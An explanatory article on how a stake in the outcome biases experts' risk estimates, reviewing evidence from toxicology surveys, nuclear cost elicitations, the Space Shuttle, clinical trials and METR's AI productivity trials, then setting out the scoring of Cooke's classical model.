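# Calibrating Risk Estimates from Experts Who Have a Stake in the Answer

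## Expert risk estimates and what a stake does to them

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as probabilities and combining them. Nuclear regulators, food-safety agencies and engineers use it when they need a number for a decision and nobody can measure it in time. The experts who know a safety measure best are often the people who built it, sell it or need it approved. They therefore have a stake, which is anything an expert stands to gain or lose from their answer or the decision it informs, such as money, a job, a reputation or an approval. An expert with a stake in the answer is an interested respondent.

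Data are lacking in two common situations, when failures are so rare that the record holds almost none and when a measure is so new that it has no record. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 guide by Meyer and Booker for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives an example of each. The first is severe reactor accidents. The second is natural gas as a car fuel, which companies were proposing in the early 1980s, when little was known about its safety. A panel of experts estimated the relative safety of the new fuels by considering their physical properties and possible accidents.

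The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* advises agencies to collect data when they can, rather than use expert elicitation to save money. It also calls for experts free of conflicts of interest "to the extent practical", and for disclosure of any conflict at the start. The words "to the extent practical" matter a great deal for a new safety measure, because most of the people who understand it in its first years may work for its makers. A panel without them could be impartial but badly informed.

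### What an elicited answer looks like

The target question is the one whose answer the decision depends on but nobody yet knows, such as whether a flood gate will jam during the next major flood. An expert can answer with a single probability, say 2%.

Other target questions concern a quantity, such as how often gates of this type jam in 1,000 openings. For these, the expert gives quantiles, values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose her 5% quantile is 0.5, her 50% quantile (the median) is 2 and her 95% quantile is 9. She thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 2 as below it, and that it has a 10% chance of being outside the range from 0.5 to 9.

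Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend the quantile form when a probability can be interpreted as a frequency, because it records how unsure the expert is about the rate. For a one-off event, bounds around a probability have no clear meaning. Hanea and colleagues still suggest asking for them because they think considering extremes improves the best estimate, but they admit that this has not been tested enough.

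Three properties of such answers need separate names.

- **Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many questions. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days is well calibrated, at that level, if it rains on about 20 of them.
- **Overconfidence** is stating ranges that are too narrow, in whatever direction the errors fall. Meyer and Booker report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the truth only 30 to 60% of the time. Quizzes and feedback did not get them past 70%.
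- **Optimism** is putting a risk too low, or the effect of a safety measure too high. An engineer who expects 2 jams in 1,000 openings, where the true rate is 8, is optimistic.

Researchers use the term "overconfidence" in different ways. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, apply it to both overestimation and excessive precision. Separating the two is useful because they need different corrections. An analyst can correct a range that is too narrow by widening it, but widening it on both sides doesn't correct a median that is too low.

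Calibration can only be measured across many answers, so an analyst cannot judge it from a single target question. That is one reason some analysts also ask their experts seed questions, which are questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

### Motivational and cognitive bias

An expert with a stake in the answer may give a low estimate for reasons other than the stake. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer given by a formal rule, such as a rule of probability. In a motivational bias, the desirability of an event, outcome or choice influences the judgment. One of their examples is an expert who knowingly gives an optimistic forecast for the option he prefers. Another is software developers who underestimate how long a project will take even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing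 by misstating it, so a motivational bias can be unconscious. Some cognitive biases go away once the analyst explains the logic or splits the question into parts, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class every motivational bias as hard to correct.

Meyer and Booker distinguish motivational from cognitive bias differently. For them, motivational bias occurs when the elicitation alters what experts report, for instance because they want approval, and cognitive bias occurs when experts' thinking breaks statistical or logical rules. Motivational bias is therefore measured against the expert's own belief. This definition fits an engineer who shades a figure because the true one would irritate his supervisor, but it fits poorly when an engineer's hopes have already shaped what he believes, since his report and his belief then agree. Meyer and Booker nonetheless list wishful thinking as a motivational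 bias, and they note that it is also called "conflict of interest" because it is strongest in people who gain by their answers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition easily covers this case.

Still, cognitive and motivational biases can be hard to tell apart. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes experiments in which psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 more than they had predicted. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat this as a cognitive error in which people look closely at the plan in front of them and ignore how similar plans turned out. It looks a lot like the software example that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call motivational. Whichever label is right, the students' forecasts were too short even though they had no approval to win with them. Removing a safety team's stake might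 therefore leave part of its optimism in place.

Asking experts whether they are biased does not help much. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount a study in which researchers gave experienced estate agents different listing prices for the same house. The listing prices influenced the agents' valuations, but the agents maintained that the price had played no part, even after hearing the results.

Meyer and Booker concede that motivational bias is hard to measure, because nobody has the expert's unaltered answer to compare with the altered one. In their own work, they had noticed wishful thinking in only a few projects, in which managers forecast whether they would meet their milestones on time. This may be because wishful thinking is rare, or because it is easier to detect when a forecast can be checked against a milestone's date.

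### Three ways to a low estimate

Suppose a team has built a safeguard and estimates a 0.1% chance that it fails in any given year. The regulator will accept the safeguard at 0.1% but would refuse it at 1%, which is the estimate a well-informed outsider with no stake would give. The team's figure could have come about in at least three ways.

The team may sincerely believe its optimistic risk estimate of 0.1%. It spent two years finding and fixing faults, and when its members imagine a failure, they imagine the faults they know about, which they have already fixed.

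The applicant may be deliberately understating the risk. For example, its own working estimate might be 1%, but it writes 0.1% on the form because it wants the approval.

Or the process may have **selected or steered** the respondents. Suppose a manager asks ten engineers for estimates, and they answer honestly and independently. Their answers scatter around 1%, with a one-in-six chance that any given answer is 0.1% or lower. The chance that at least one of the ten answers is that low is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. The manager then puts forward the engineer with the lowest figure, perhaps cynically, perhaps because that engineer sounded the most sure of the design. The wording of the question can also steer respondents toward a low figure. If the form asks for the failure probability "provided operators follow the manual", and most failures would begin with an operator who does not, 0.1%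 may be an honest and even correct answer to a question the regulator did not mean to ask.

Researchers on infrastructure costs have argued about these routes for decades, mostly about sincere optimism and deliberate understatement. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes optimism bias as self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate deception by planners to win approval and funding. Steering gets less attention, though Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that analysts have an incentive to please the local government that hires them, partly because they want to be hired for its next project. If clients keep rehiring the analysts whose estimates they like, estimates will shift towards what clients want, even if no one lies. Meyer and Booker describe subtler pressures. An interviewer who leans forward with interest may lead experts to exaggerate, and members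 of a group may silently go along with someone they respect.

All three histories produce the same 0.1% on the form, and the safeguard will fail at the same rate whichever is true. Operating data could therefore show that the figure was too low, but not why. To find out why, an investigator needs a record of how the figure was produced.

Deliberate understatement tends to leave a higher figure somewhere other than the form, such as in an internal memo or an insurance application. Sincere optimists use the same figure throughout, including when they spend their own money and when nothing depends on their answer. Selection can be detected from the list of everyone the manager asked and their first answers, and steering from the drafts of the question. The absence of a damning memo is only weak evidence of sincerity, since people who expect an audit write less down. Teams may also combine these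 routes, as when a manager picks a hopeful engineer and an executive rounds her figure down.

Outsiders rarely get that record, so researchers have tried to infer motive from patterns across many projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) examines 258 transport projects and argues that lying explains the underestimates. Honest technical mistakes should make some estimates too high and others too low, but nearly nine in ten of the projects cost more than forecast. Sincere optimists should learn from experience, but the paper finds no improvement in the forecasts over 70 years.

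The one-sided errors are strong evidence against random error as the explanation. The argument from learning is weaker. It assumes that forecasters see how their projects end and can correct themselves, and the thesis students are a reminder that people repeat this kind of mistake. Selection could also produce one-sided errors. If funders choose the projects that look cheapest, the chosen projects' estimates will on average be too low, even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased, and this will continue as long as funders choose that way. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that cognitive bias dominates in small projects that top management ignores, and that deliberate misrepresentation dominates in big strategic ones, probably with some cognitive bias as well. On that view, a safeguard that an approval depends on belongs with the big projects, but the propositions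 only suggest where to look and can't establish what a particular team is doing.

Testimony can be more direct evidence of intent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that, according to a later premier of New South Wales, Joe Cahill told his people to get so far with building the Sydney Opera House that no successor could stop it. The architect's son said that politicians had published a budget an eighth of the real one. The son's claim is much better evidence of deliberate understatement than any cost overrun, but he has a stake too, because his father took the blame for the overrun.

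### Stakes that push estimates up

A stake can also push an estimate up. A researcher with a grant to study a danger has a reason to find it large, and so does a firm that sells protection against it. If the safeguard team's main competitor reviewed the 0.1% figure, its own estimate might well be too high.

Fear of blame biases estimates in the same direction. Guidance on elicitation from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, gives four reasons for motivational bias. People may want to influence the decision. They may expect others to judge them on the outcome, and so give conservative estimates. They may hide uncertainty to look knowledgeable, or they may not want to contradict a position they have taken publicly. Hiding uncertainty produces overconfidence, but need not move the estimate up or down. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt add that some risk assessors are deliberately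 cautious at every step of a calculation. This caution compounds, so doubling each of three factors that are multiplied together makes the final risk eight times too high.

An analyst who knows only that a respondent has a stake therefore does not know which way to correct the estimate. The analyst also has to work out what the respondent stands to gain, and from which answer. This is easy for the safeguard team, because a low figure makes approval more likely. It is harder for an academic who consults for the team and also holds grants to study how such safeguards fail.

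### What one quiet year can show

Suppose the regulator approves the safeguard and a year passes without a failure. This is very little evidence that the team's estimate was right, though the team may feel vindicated. If the yearly failure probability is p, a year without a failure has probability 1 − p, which is 99.9% if the team is right and 99% if the outsider's 1% is right. Even at a failure probability of 10%, nine years in ten would pass without a failure.

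An observer who began undecided between the team's estimate of 0.1% and 1% should be about 50.2% confident in the team's estimate after one quiet year, and about 52% confident after ten. Rejecting 1% at the usual 5% significance level takes 299 quiet years, or one quiet year from 299 identical safeguards that fail independently. Showing by the same standard that the probability is no higher than 0.1% takes 2,995 years or safeguards.

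A failure would be far more informative. It is ten times as likely under the outsider's figure as under the team's, so the undecided observer should become about 91% confident in the outsider's figure. The team could still answer that a one-in-a-thousand event had occurred, which its estimate does allow.

Feedback on an estimate like this is therefore slow, and it mostly makes the team's estimate look right. Railway planners at least learn what their project finally cost. If the true probability of failure is 1% a year, the safeguard team has a 74% chance of seeing no failure in thirty years, and its members could retire still believing the probability is 0.1%.

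## Evidence that a stake shifts risk estimates

Builders of a safeguard that rarely fails get little feedback, so researchers have had to find other ways to test whether a stake lowers risk estimates. Some have asked experts with different employers the same question, and others have collected forecasts that could be checked within a few years. In many of these studies, though not all, experts with a stake were more optimistic. Hardly any of the studies can show that the stake was the cause, and some people with no obvious money at stake have been just as optimistic.

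Industry experts can give lower risk estimates than academics even if their employers didn't cause the difference. Suppose 100 people qualify as toxicologists, half of them relaxed about chemicals and half worried. If 40 of the relaxed ones and 10 of the worried ones take jobs in industry, and the rest go to universities, a survey will find that 80% of industry toxicologists are relaxed, compared with 20% of academics, even though no employer has changed anyone's mind. Industry toxicologists may also know things about their products that academics don't, in which case their lower estimates could be more accurate.

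### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists have to judge whether a chemical that harms rats or mice will also harm people. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes their survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology (published in full in 1992, under Neil's former surname, Kraus). It reports an "affiliation bias", in which toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

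*Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated much of the survey in Canada in 1993, with replies from 150 of the national society's 490 members. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) did the same in Britain, with replies from 312 of 857 members. Two of the statements the surveys put to toxicologists are especially useful here. One was that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The other was the more general claim that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

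| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: US | 22% | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Canada | 42.1% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans: Britain | 29.7% | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones: Canada | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones: Britain | 51.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |

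In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept the cancer statement, but the gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had 37 to 60 members each, and even two groups of 60 would give a margin of error of about 18 points, which is larger than the gap. The British gap is also within its margin of error, although Slovic and colleagues describe the effects of affiliation across the British survey as statistically significant. The agreement between countries is better evidence than the Canadian or British figure alone.

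On the general statement, the Canadian groups barely differed, and in Britain industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did. Industry toxicologists may trust animal tests except when a result counts against a product, or they may have a technical reason to doubt the cancer statement. Laboratories give animals very high doses, which can cause tumours by damaging cells in a way that lower doses would not, and 85.5% of all the British respondents agreed that animal studies overestimate human cancer risk for reasons like this. British government toxicologists, who have no products to sell, were also 15 points less likely to accept the cancer statement than the general one.

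In the British survey, toxicologists rated 29 hazards, and academics were much more likely than industry employees to call some of them a moderate or high risk. These included workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, as one would expect if industry toxicologists were protecting their employers, but also suntanning and alcoholic drinks. A chemical company has little stake in how its toxicologists rate suntanning, so at least part of the gap probably reflects a general outlook on risk that people bring to the job or acquire there.

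Other evidence points to such an outlook. In Canada, people who rated one hazard as high tended to rate unrelated hazards as high too. For example, ratings of nuclear power and street drugs had a correlation of 0.32. Women in the British survey gave higher ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry employees, so gender could explain some of the apparent effect of employers. Slovic and colleagues also found that academics had less experience of risk assessment, and warned for both countries that they could not separate the causes.

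The surveys can't establish which group was right, because nobody knows the true answers to most of the questions, but they do show how much room there was for judgment. When the British toxicologists read a summary of four animal studies of a single chemical, only eight agreed with an official US panel on all four. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews, ideologies and values influence scientists' views of risk, particularly when the scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Experts assessing a new safety measure with no operating record are likely to be working at those limits.

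### Nuclear waste and the cost of reactors

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) examined the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

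Controlling for field addresses the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, that the laboratories employ more physicists and physicists know more about radiation. It does not address differences in experience or prior belief between two physicists. Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found differences over how close environmental disaster was and whether society may impose risks on people without their consent. An employer's interest in nuclear waste would not obviously change an opinion about consent, but a general outlook could affect all of these answers.

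Estimates of what reactors will cost differ in the opposite direction. A firm that builds reactors gains if governments expect them to be cheap, so its experts might give the lowest figures. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, tested this on three elicitations with 67 American and European experts. The experts gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the cost of building various kinds of reactor in 2030. Many answered several times, for different reactors and levels of public research funding, which produced 393 median estimates.

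Díaz Anadón and colleagues then used a regression to compare experts across sectors, holding constant the reactor type, research budget and whether the expert worked in the US or Europe. Medians were about 32% higher for industry experts than for academics, and about 14% higher for public-sector experts. The model works in logarithms, so an exact conversion would put the industry figure nearer 37%. Academics were the most optimistic group, and their uncertainty ranges were no wider or narrower than those of the other groups.

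Díaz Anadón and colleagues favour knowledge as the explanation. Industry experts deal more directly than academics with labour, materials, licensing and permits, so they are more likely to consider how those costs can rise. The same reasoning may explain why American experts' cost estimates were 22% lower than those of Europeans, who had more recent experience of building reactors and watching them go over budget.

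This is a limited counterexample to the idea that industry experts always give favorable estimates for their own product. The 393 estimates come from 67 people, so they provide less evidence than 393 independent estimates would. It is also unclear which group had the larger stake. Academic nuclear engineers need research grants, and they may gain from predicting that reactors will become cheap. And since the estimates are for 2030, Díaz Anadón and colleagues could not tell whether the academics' estimates were too low or the industry experts' too high.

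Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, later pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts, covering biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture as well as nuclear power. They concluded that some of the biases they measured were specific to a technology. The 32% difference for reactors may therefore not apply to solar panels, where the difference could even have the opposite sign.

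### Forecasts that events later tested

Comparing estimates with what happened can show which group was right. The best-known case is the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be one shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

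NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 missions. With only two losses, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, but even this range excludes the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At that risk per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% at a risk of 1 in 100.

That comparison is a little unfair to the managers. Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger exploded, so the engineers' estimate should not get credit for predicting that loss. In the 110 flights after Challenger, one shuttle was lost, Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 0.1% by the managers' estimate and 67% by the engineers'. The managers still do very badly, even though NASA had changed the shuttle after the Challenger accident to make it safer.

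Feynman also reported failure estimates for the main engines alone. NASA managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Among the engineers, those with less of a stake in the engine gave higher estimates, as one would expect if a stake lowers estimates.

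However, Feynman was investigating an accident and did not draw a sample. He reported the figures he came across, including one from a single independent engineer. Managers and engineers also differed in what they knew, since the engineers worked with the hardware and many managers did not. Feynman suggested that managers might have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or that they might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Everyone at NASA also had some stake in the shuttle. The case therefore shows that an organisation's official figure can be wrong by a factor of about a thousand, but not how much of that error came from a stake.

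*Principal Investigators Over-Optimistically Forecast Scientific and Operational Outcomes for Clinical Trials* (Benjamin et al., 2022) reports a survey of the researchers in charge of newly registered trials. They estimated the probability that their trial would succeed on its main outcome, that it would recruit enough patients, and that it would finish on time. About 740 investigators replied, roughly one in six of those who received the survey. Compared with the actual results, their forecasts were too high on average for all three events.

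Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 for the main outcome, 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for finishing on time. An investigator who gave every trial a 90% chance of finishing on time when only 40% did would score 0.49, slightly better than 0.52.

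The investigators had some relevant knowledge, because they gave higher probabilities to trials that later succeeded than to trials that failed. They were better at ranking trials than at estimating how likely trials were to succeed overall. This distinction is useful for safety estimates because an engineer may correctly say that one valve is more reliable than another and still put both failure rates too low.

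Investigators want their trials to work, and their careers may depend on it. But Benjamin and colleagues had no comparison group of uninvolved researchers forecasting the same trials, so we cannot tell how much of the investigators' optimism came from having a stake. Their worst forecasts were about finishing on time, and the thesis students, who had no funder to impress, made much the same error when predicting their own completion dates. The low response rate could also have skewed the results if confident investigators were more willing to reply.

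### Optimism without an obvious financial stake

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI coding tools that came closer to measuring how wrong people can be about something they use every day. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for it.

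The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

Randomisation makes the 19% slowdown credible because it prevents developers from using AI only on easy tasks. The study had 16 developers, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers reported their own working times, although Becker and colleagues checked many against screen recordings. The result applies to early-2025 tools in large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, and Becker and colleagues caution that it does not mean AI tools slow down developers in general.

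METR paid the developers $150 an hour whatever the result, so they had no direct financial reason to believe in the tools. They may have had other reasons, such as enjoying the tools. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person could easily mistake less effort for less time. Developers also lacked feedback, since they saw how long a task took with AI but never how long the same task would have taken without it. The builders of a safeguard face a similar problem after a year with no incidents, because they can't observe what would have happened without the safeguard.

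Like the trial investigators, the developers were better at ranking than at estimating levels, and their error was mainly in the average effect of AI. Tasks they expected to take longer generally did, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest gains from it.

Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to forecast the result and offered them money for accuracy. The 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted a reduction of 38%. The 34 economists, mostly academics and PhD students, predicted 39%. People in machine learning have more to gain from AI's success than economists do, so if a stake had inflated the forecasts, theirs should have been higher. This comparison shows no effect of affiliation, but it is crude because the machine-learning average combines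 academics with company employees. Both groups were also more optimistic than the developers who would do the work. Replacing insiders with better-informed outsiders helps little if the outsiders share the same general belief.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools and ran into a different difficulty. METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom were in the original study. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

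METR does not trust these estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

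Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Using AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks that the true gains are probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026. The follow-up cannot settle whether developers still overestimate the benefit, because those who believed most strongly in the tools had removed themselves, or their best examples, from the test.

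The remaining evidence is self-reports, which are easy to collect and which AI developers have also gathered from their own staff. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3. METR warns that it used a convenience sample and that only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

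METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and have corrected for it, but says they may have overcorrected or may do different kinds of work. The staff also have a stake in the answer, because their employer became known for finding that AI slowed developers down, and a low answer agrees with that finding. The survey has no measured output to compare with the answers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

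### Which designs can isolate a stake

The table compares the designs by what they can rule out. "Self-selection" includes people choosing an employer that suits what they already believe.

| Design | Shows whether estimates were wrong | Separates stake from knowledge | Separates stake from prior belief and self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare experts with different employers | No | No | No |
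| Compare employers while holding the field constant | No | Partly | No |
| Add hazards that no employer has an interest in | No | No | Partly |
| Compare interested forecasts with outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Ask the same people before and after they gain a stake | Only if the answer becomes known | Partly | Mostly |
| Assign the stake at random | Only if the answer becomes known | Yes | Yes |

Because METR's trial randomly assigned the use of AI and not a stake in the answer, it measured the size of the developers' error well but revealed little about its cause.

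To isolate the effect of a stake, a researcher might give 40 engineers the same file on a safeguard, randomly choose 20 to receive a bonus if a regulator approves the safeguard, and ask all 40 to estimate how often it fails. Random selection should make the two groups' knowledge and beliefs similar on average, so a clear difference between their estimates would be due to the bonus. The experiment would still miss much of what happens to a real team, whose members spend years on a design and come to see it as their own. Outside the laboratory, the studies that come closest to isolating this effect are comparisons of different banks' risk models for the same borrower and an experiment that changed who paid pollution auditors.

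Asking people before and after they join a project would capture more of that long attachment. A company could ask an engineer on her first day how likely a type of safeguard is to fail, then ask again two years later. A lower estimate might mean that she had grown attached to the design or that she had learned it works. Comparing her estimates with those of an outside colleague who read the same test reports would help separate these explanations, although he would lack her daily experience of the hardware.

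The cause determines what an analyst should do with the estimate. Suppose an analyst assumed that reactor builders understate their costs and raised the industry experts' figures by a fifth. Those figures were already 32% above the academics', so the correction would put them 58% above. If the industry experts gave higher figures because they knew about licensing and labour, the analyst would be correcting for optimism they did not have.

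## How the Cooke classical model scores experts

An analyst can test an expert on questions with known answers instead of guessing at her errors from who employs her. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a form of structured expert elicitation around such tests. Experts answer these seed questions as well as the target questions, and those who do well on the seeds get more weight in the final estimate. The method is called the classical model because its scoring borrows from classical hypothesis testing. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) count more than a hundred panels that have used it, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive fish.

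### Choosing questions and interviewing experts

Seed questions only work if the experts don't know the answers, so upcoming reports are a good source. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) give the example of asking experts in November about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December. They prefer predictions in the same field as the target questions, and would use questions about the past in a neighbouring field only as a last resort. General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work because an expert's score on them does not predict how well she does in her own field.

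When the target is a rare event, the seeds often have to come from milder conditions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a Dutch study of dike failure in which experts estimated the ratio between predicted and measured water levels. The seeds concerned water about 2 metres above the baseline, and the targets concerned water more than 3.5 metres above it. In a study of space debris, the seeds failed completely because they required experts to estimate how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years, and the experts had no year-by-year knowledge. They assumed steady growth, but the real numbers went up and down almost at random.

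One expert first tries out the questions. The panel then meets to discuss the issues, practise on about five seeds and learn how the scoring works. After that, the analyst usually interviews each expert separately, for half a day at most, and asks for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target. Most of the studies that Cooke and Goossens review took one to three person-months.

The model has no rule for experts who have a stake in the answer. They may have to declare conflicts of interest on a consent form, but the declaration does not affect their weight. One of Cooke's principles, fairness, is that nobody should judge the experts before their answers are scored. Cooke and Goossens contrast this with "political consensus", in which the organiser invites equal numbers of experts from each stakeholder group and weights them equally. In the classical model, a safeguard's designer and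 its fiercest critic start out equal, and the model then weights each of them by their answers to the seed questions.

### Treating each expert as a hypothesis

Three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. The expert gives the truth a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Over many questions, these probabilities form a statistical hypothesis about how often the truth will land in each bin, which the analyst can test.

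Colson and Cooke begin with a simpler version of the test that checks only whether the truth fell inside the expert's 90% range. With ten seeds, the expert should expect to miss about once. Each further miss is harder to attribute to bad luck, because if her probabilities are right, she has a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more.

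The full test uses all four bins. The expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) are the shares of the N true values that actually fell in each bin. The relative information of s with respect to p measures how far apart they are:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing. The sum is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones, and otherwise it is positive. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2N·I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins because the four shares must add up to 1. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable would be at least as large as the observed value:

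statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I)

This score is a p-value used as a grade. A score of 1 means the shares match perfectly, and a score near 0 means a mismatch this large would be very unlikely if the expert's probabilities were right.

### An example with twenty seeds

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, each about how many people were hurt in a past accident. The table shows how many of the true values fell in each bin.

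| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.0007 |
| Expert C | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.0007 |

Expert A's counts are exactly what her quantiles imply, so I = 0 and she scores 1.

Expert B was optimistic. The harm was greater than her median in 16 of the 20 accidents, and in six it was above her 95% quantile, where she should have expected one. Her shares are (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3), so

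I = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 0.428

and 2N·I is 40 × 0.428, or about 17.1. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is that large only about 0.07% of the time.

Expert C made the opposite error and expected more harm than occurred. His counts are B's in reverse, and because the expected shares are symmetric, the sum is the same. The statistical accuracy score therefore does not show the direction of an expert's errors. An analyst has to look at the bin counts to tell whether an expert was optimistic or too cautious.

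The score also depends heavily on the outer bins. If B had given the same medians but wider ranges, her counts might have been (0, 4, 15, 1). Her medians would still have underestimated the harm in 16 of 20 cases, but her score would be about 0.03, more than 40 times her actual score.

One-sided errors like B's also occur in real panels. Cooke and Goossens report on a panel that estimated how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces. When they averaged the eight experts' estimates with equal weights, 13 of the 14 true values were above the combined medians. The combined estimates scored 0.001, while the best expert scored 0.52.

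A score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds, because each outer bin should hold one true value in 20. Most panels use about ten, which limits the score to 0.83, for counts of (1, 4, 4, 1). Hanea and Nane show how crude the score can be with so few seeds. They imagine two experts who give the same answers, except that four of the second expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.83. A true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it, so the second expert's counts are (1, 6, 2, 1) and she scores 0.39. The chi-square approximation is also poor with ten seeds. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05.

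Being exactly right can lower an expert's score. Cooke left out the distance between the expert's median and the truth because seed questions come in different units. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Cooke asks how anyone would add an error in bacteria counts to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre.

### Information, weights and the combined estimate

A well-calibrated expert can still be of little use if her ranges are very wide. The information score measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a fixed background distribution. The background is usually uniform over an interval that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, with 10% added at each end. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale instead.

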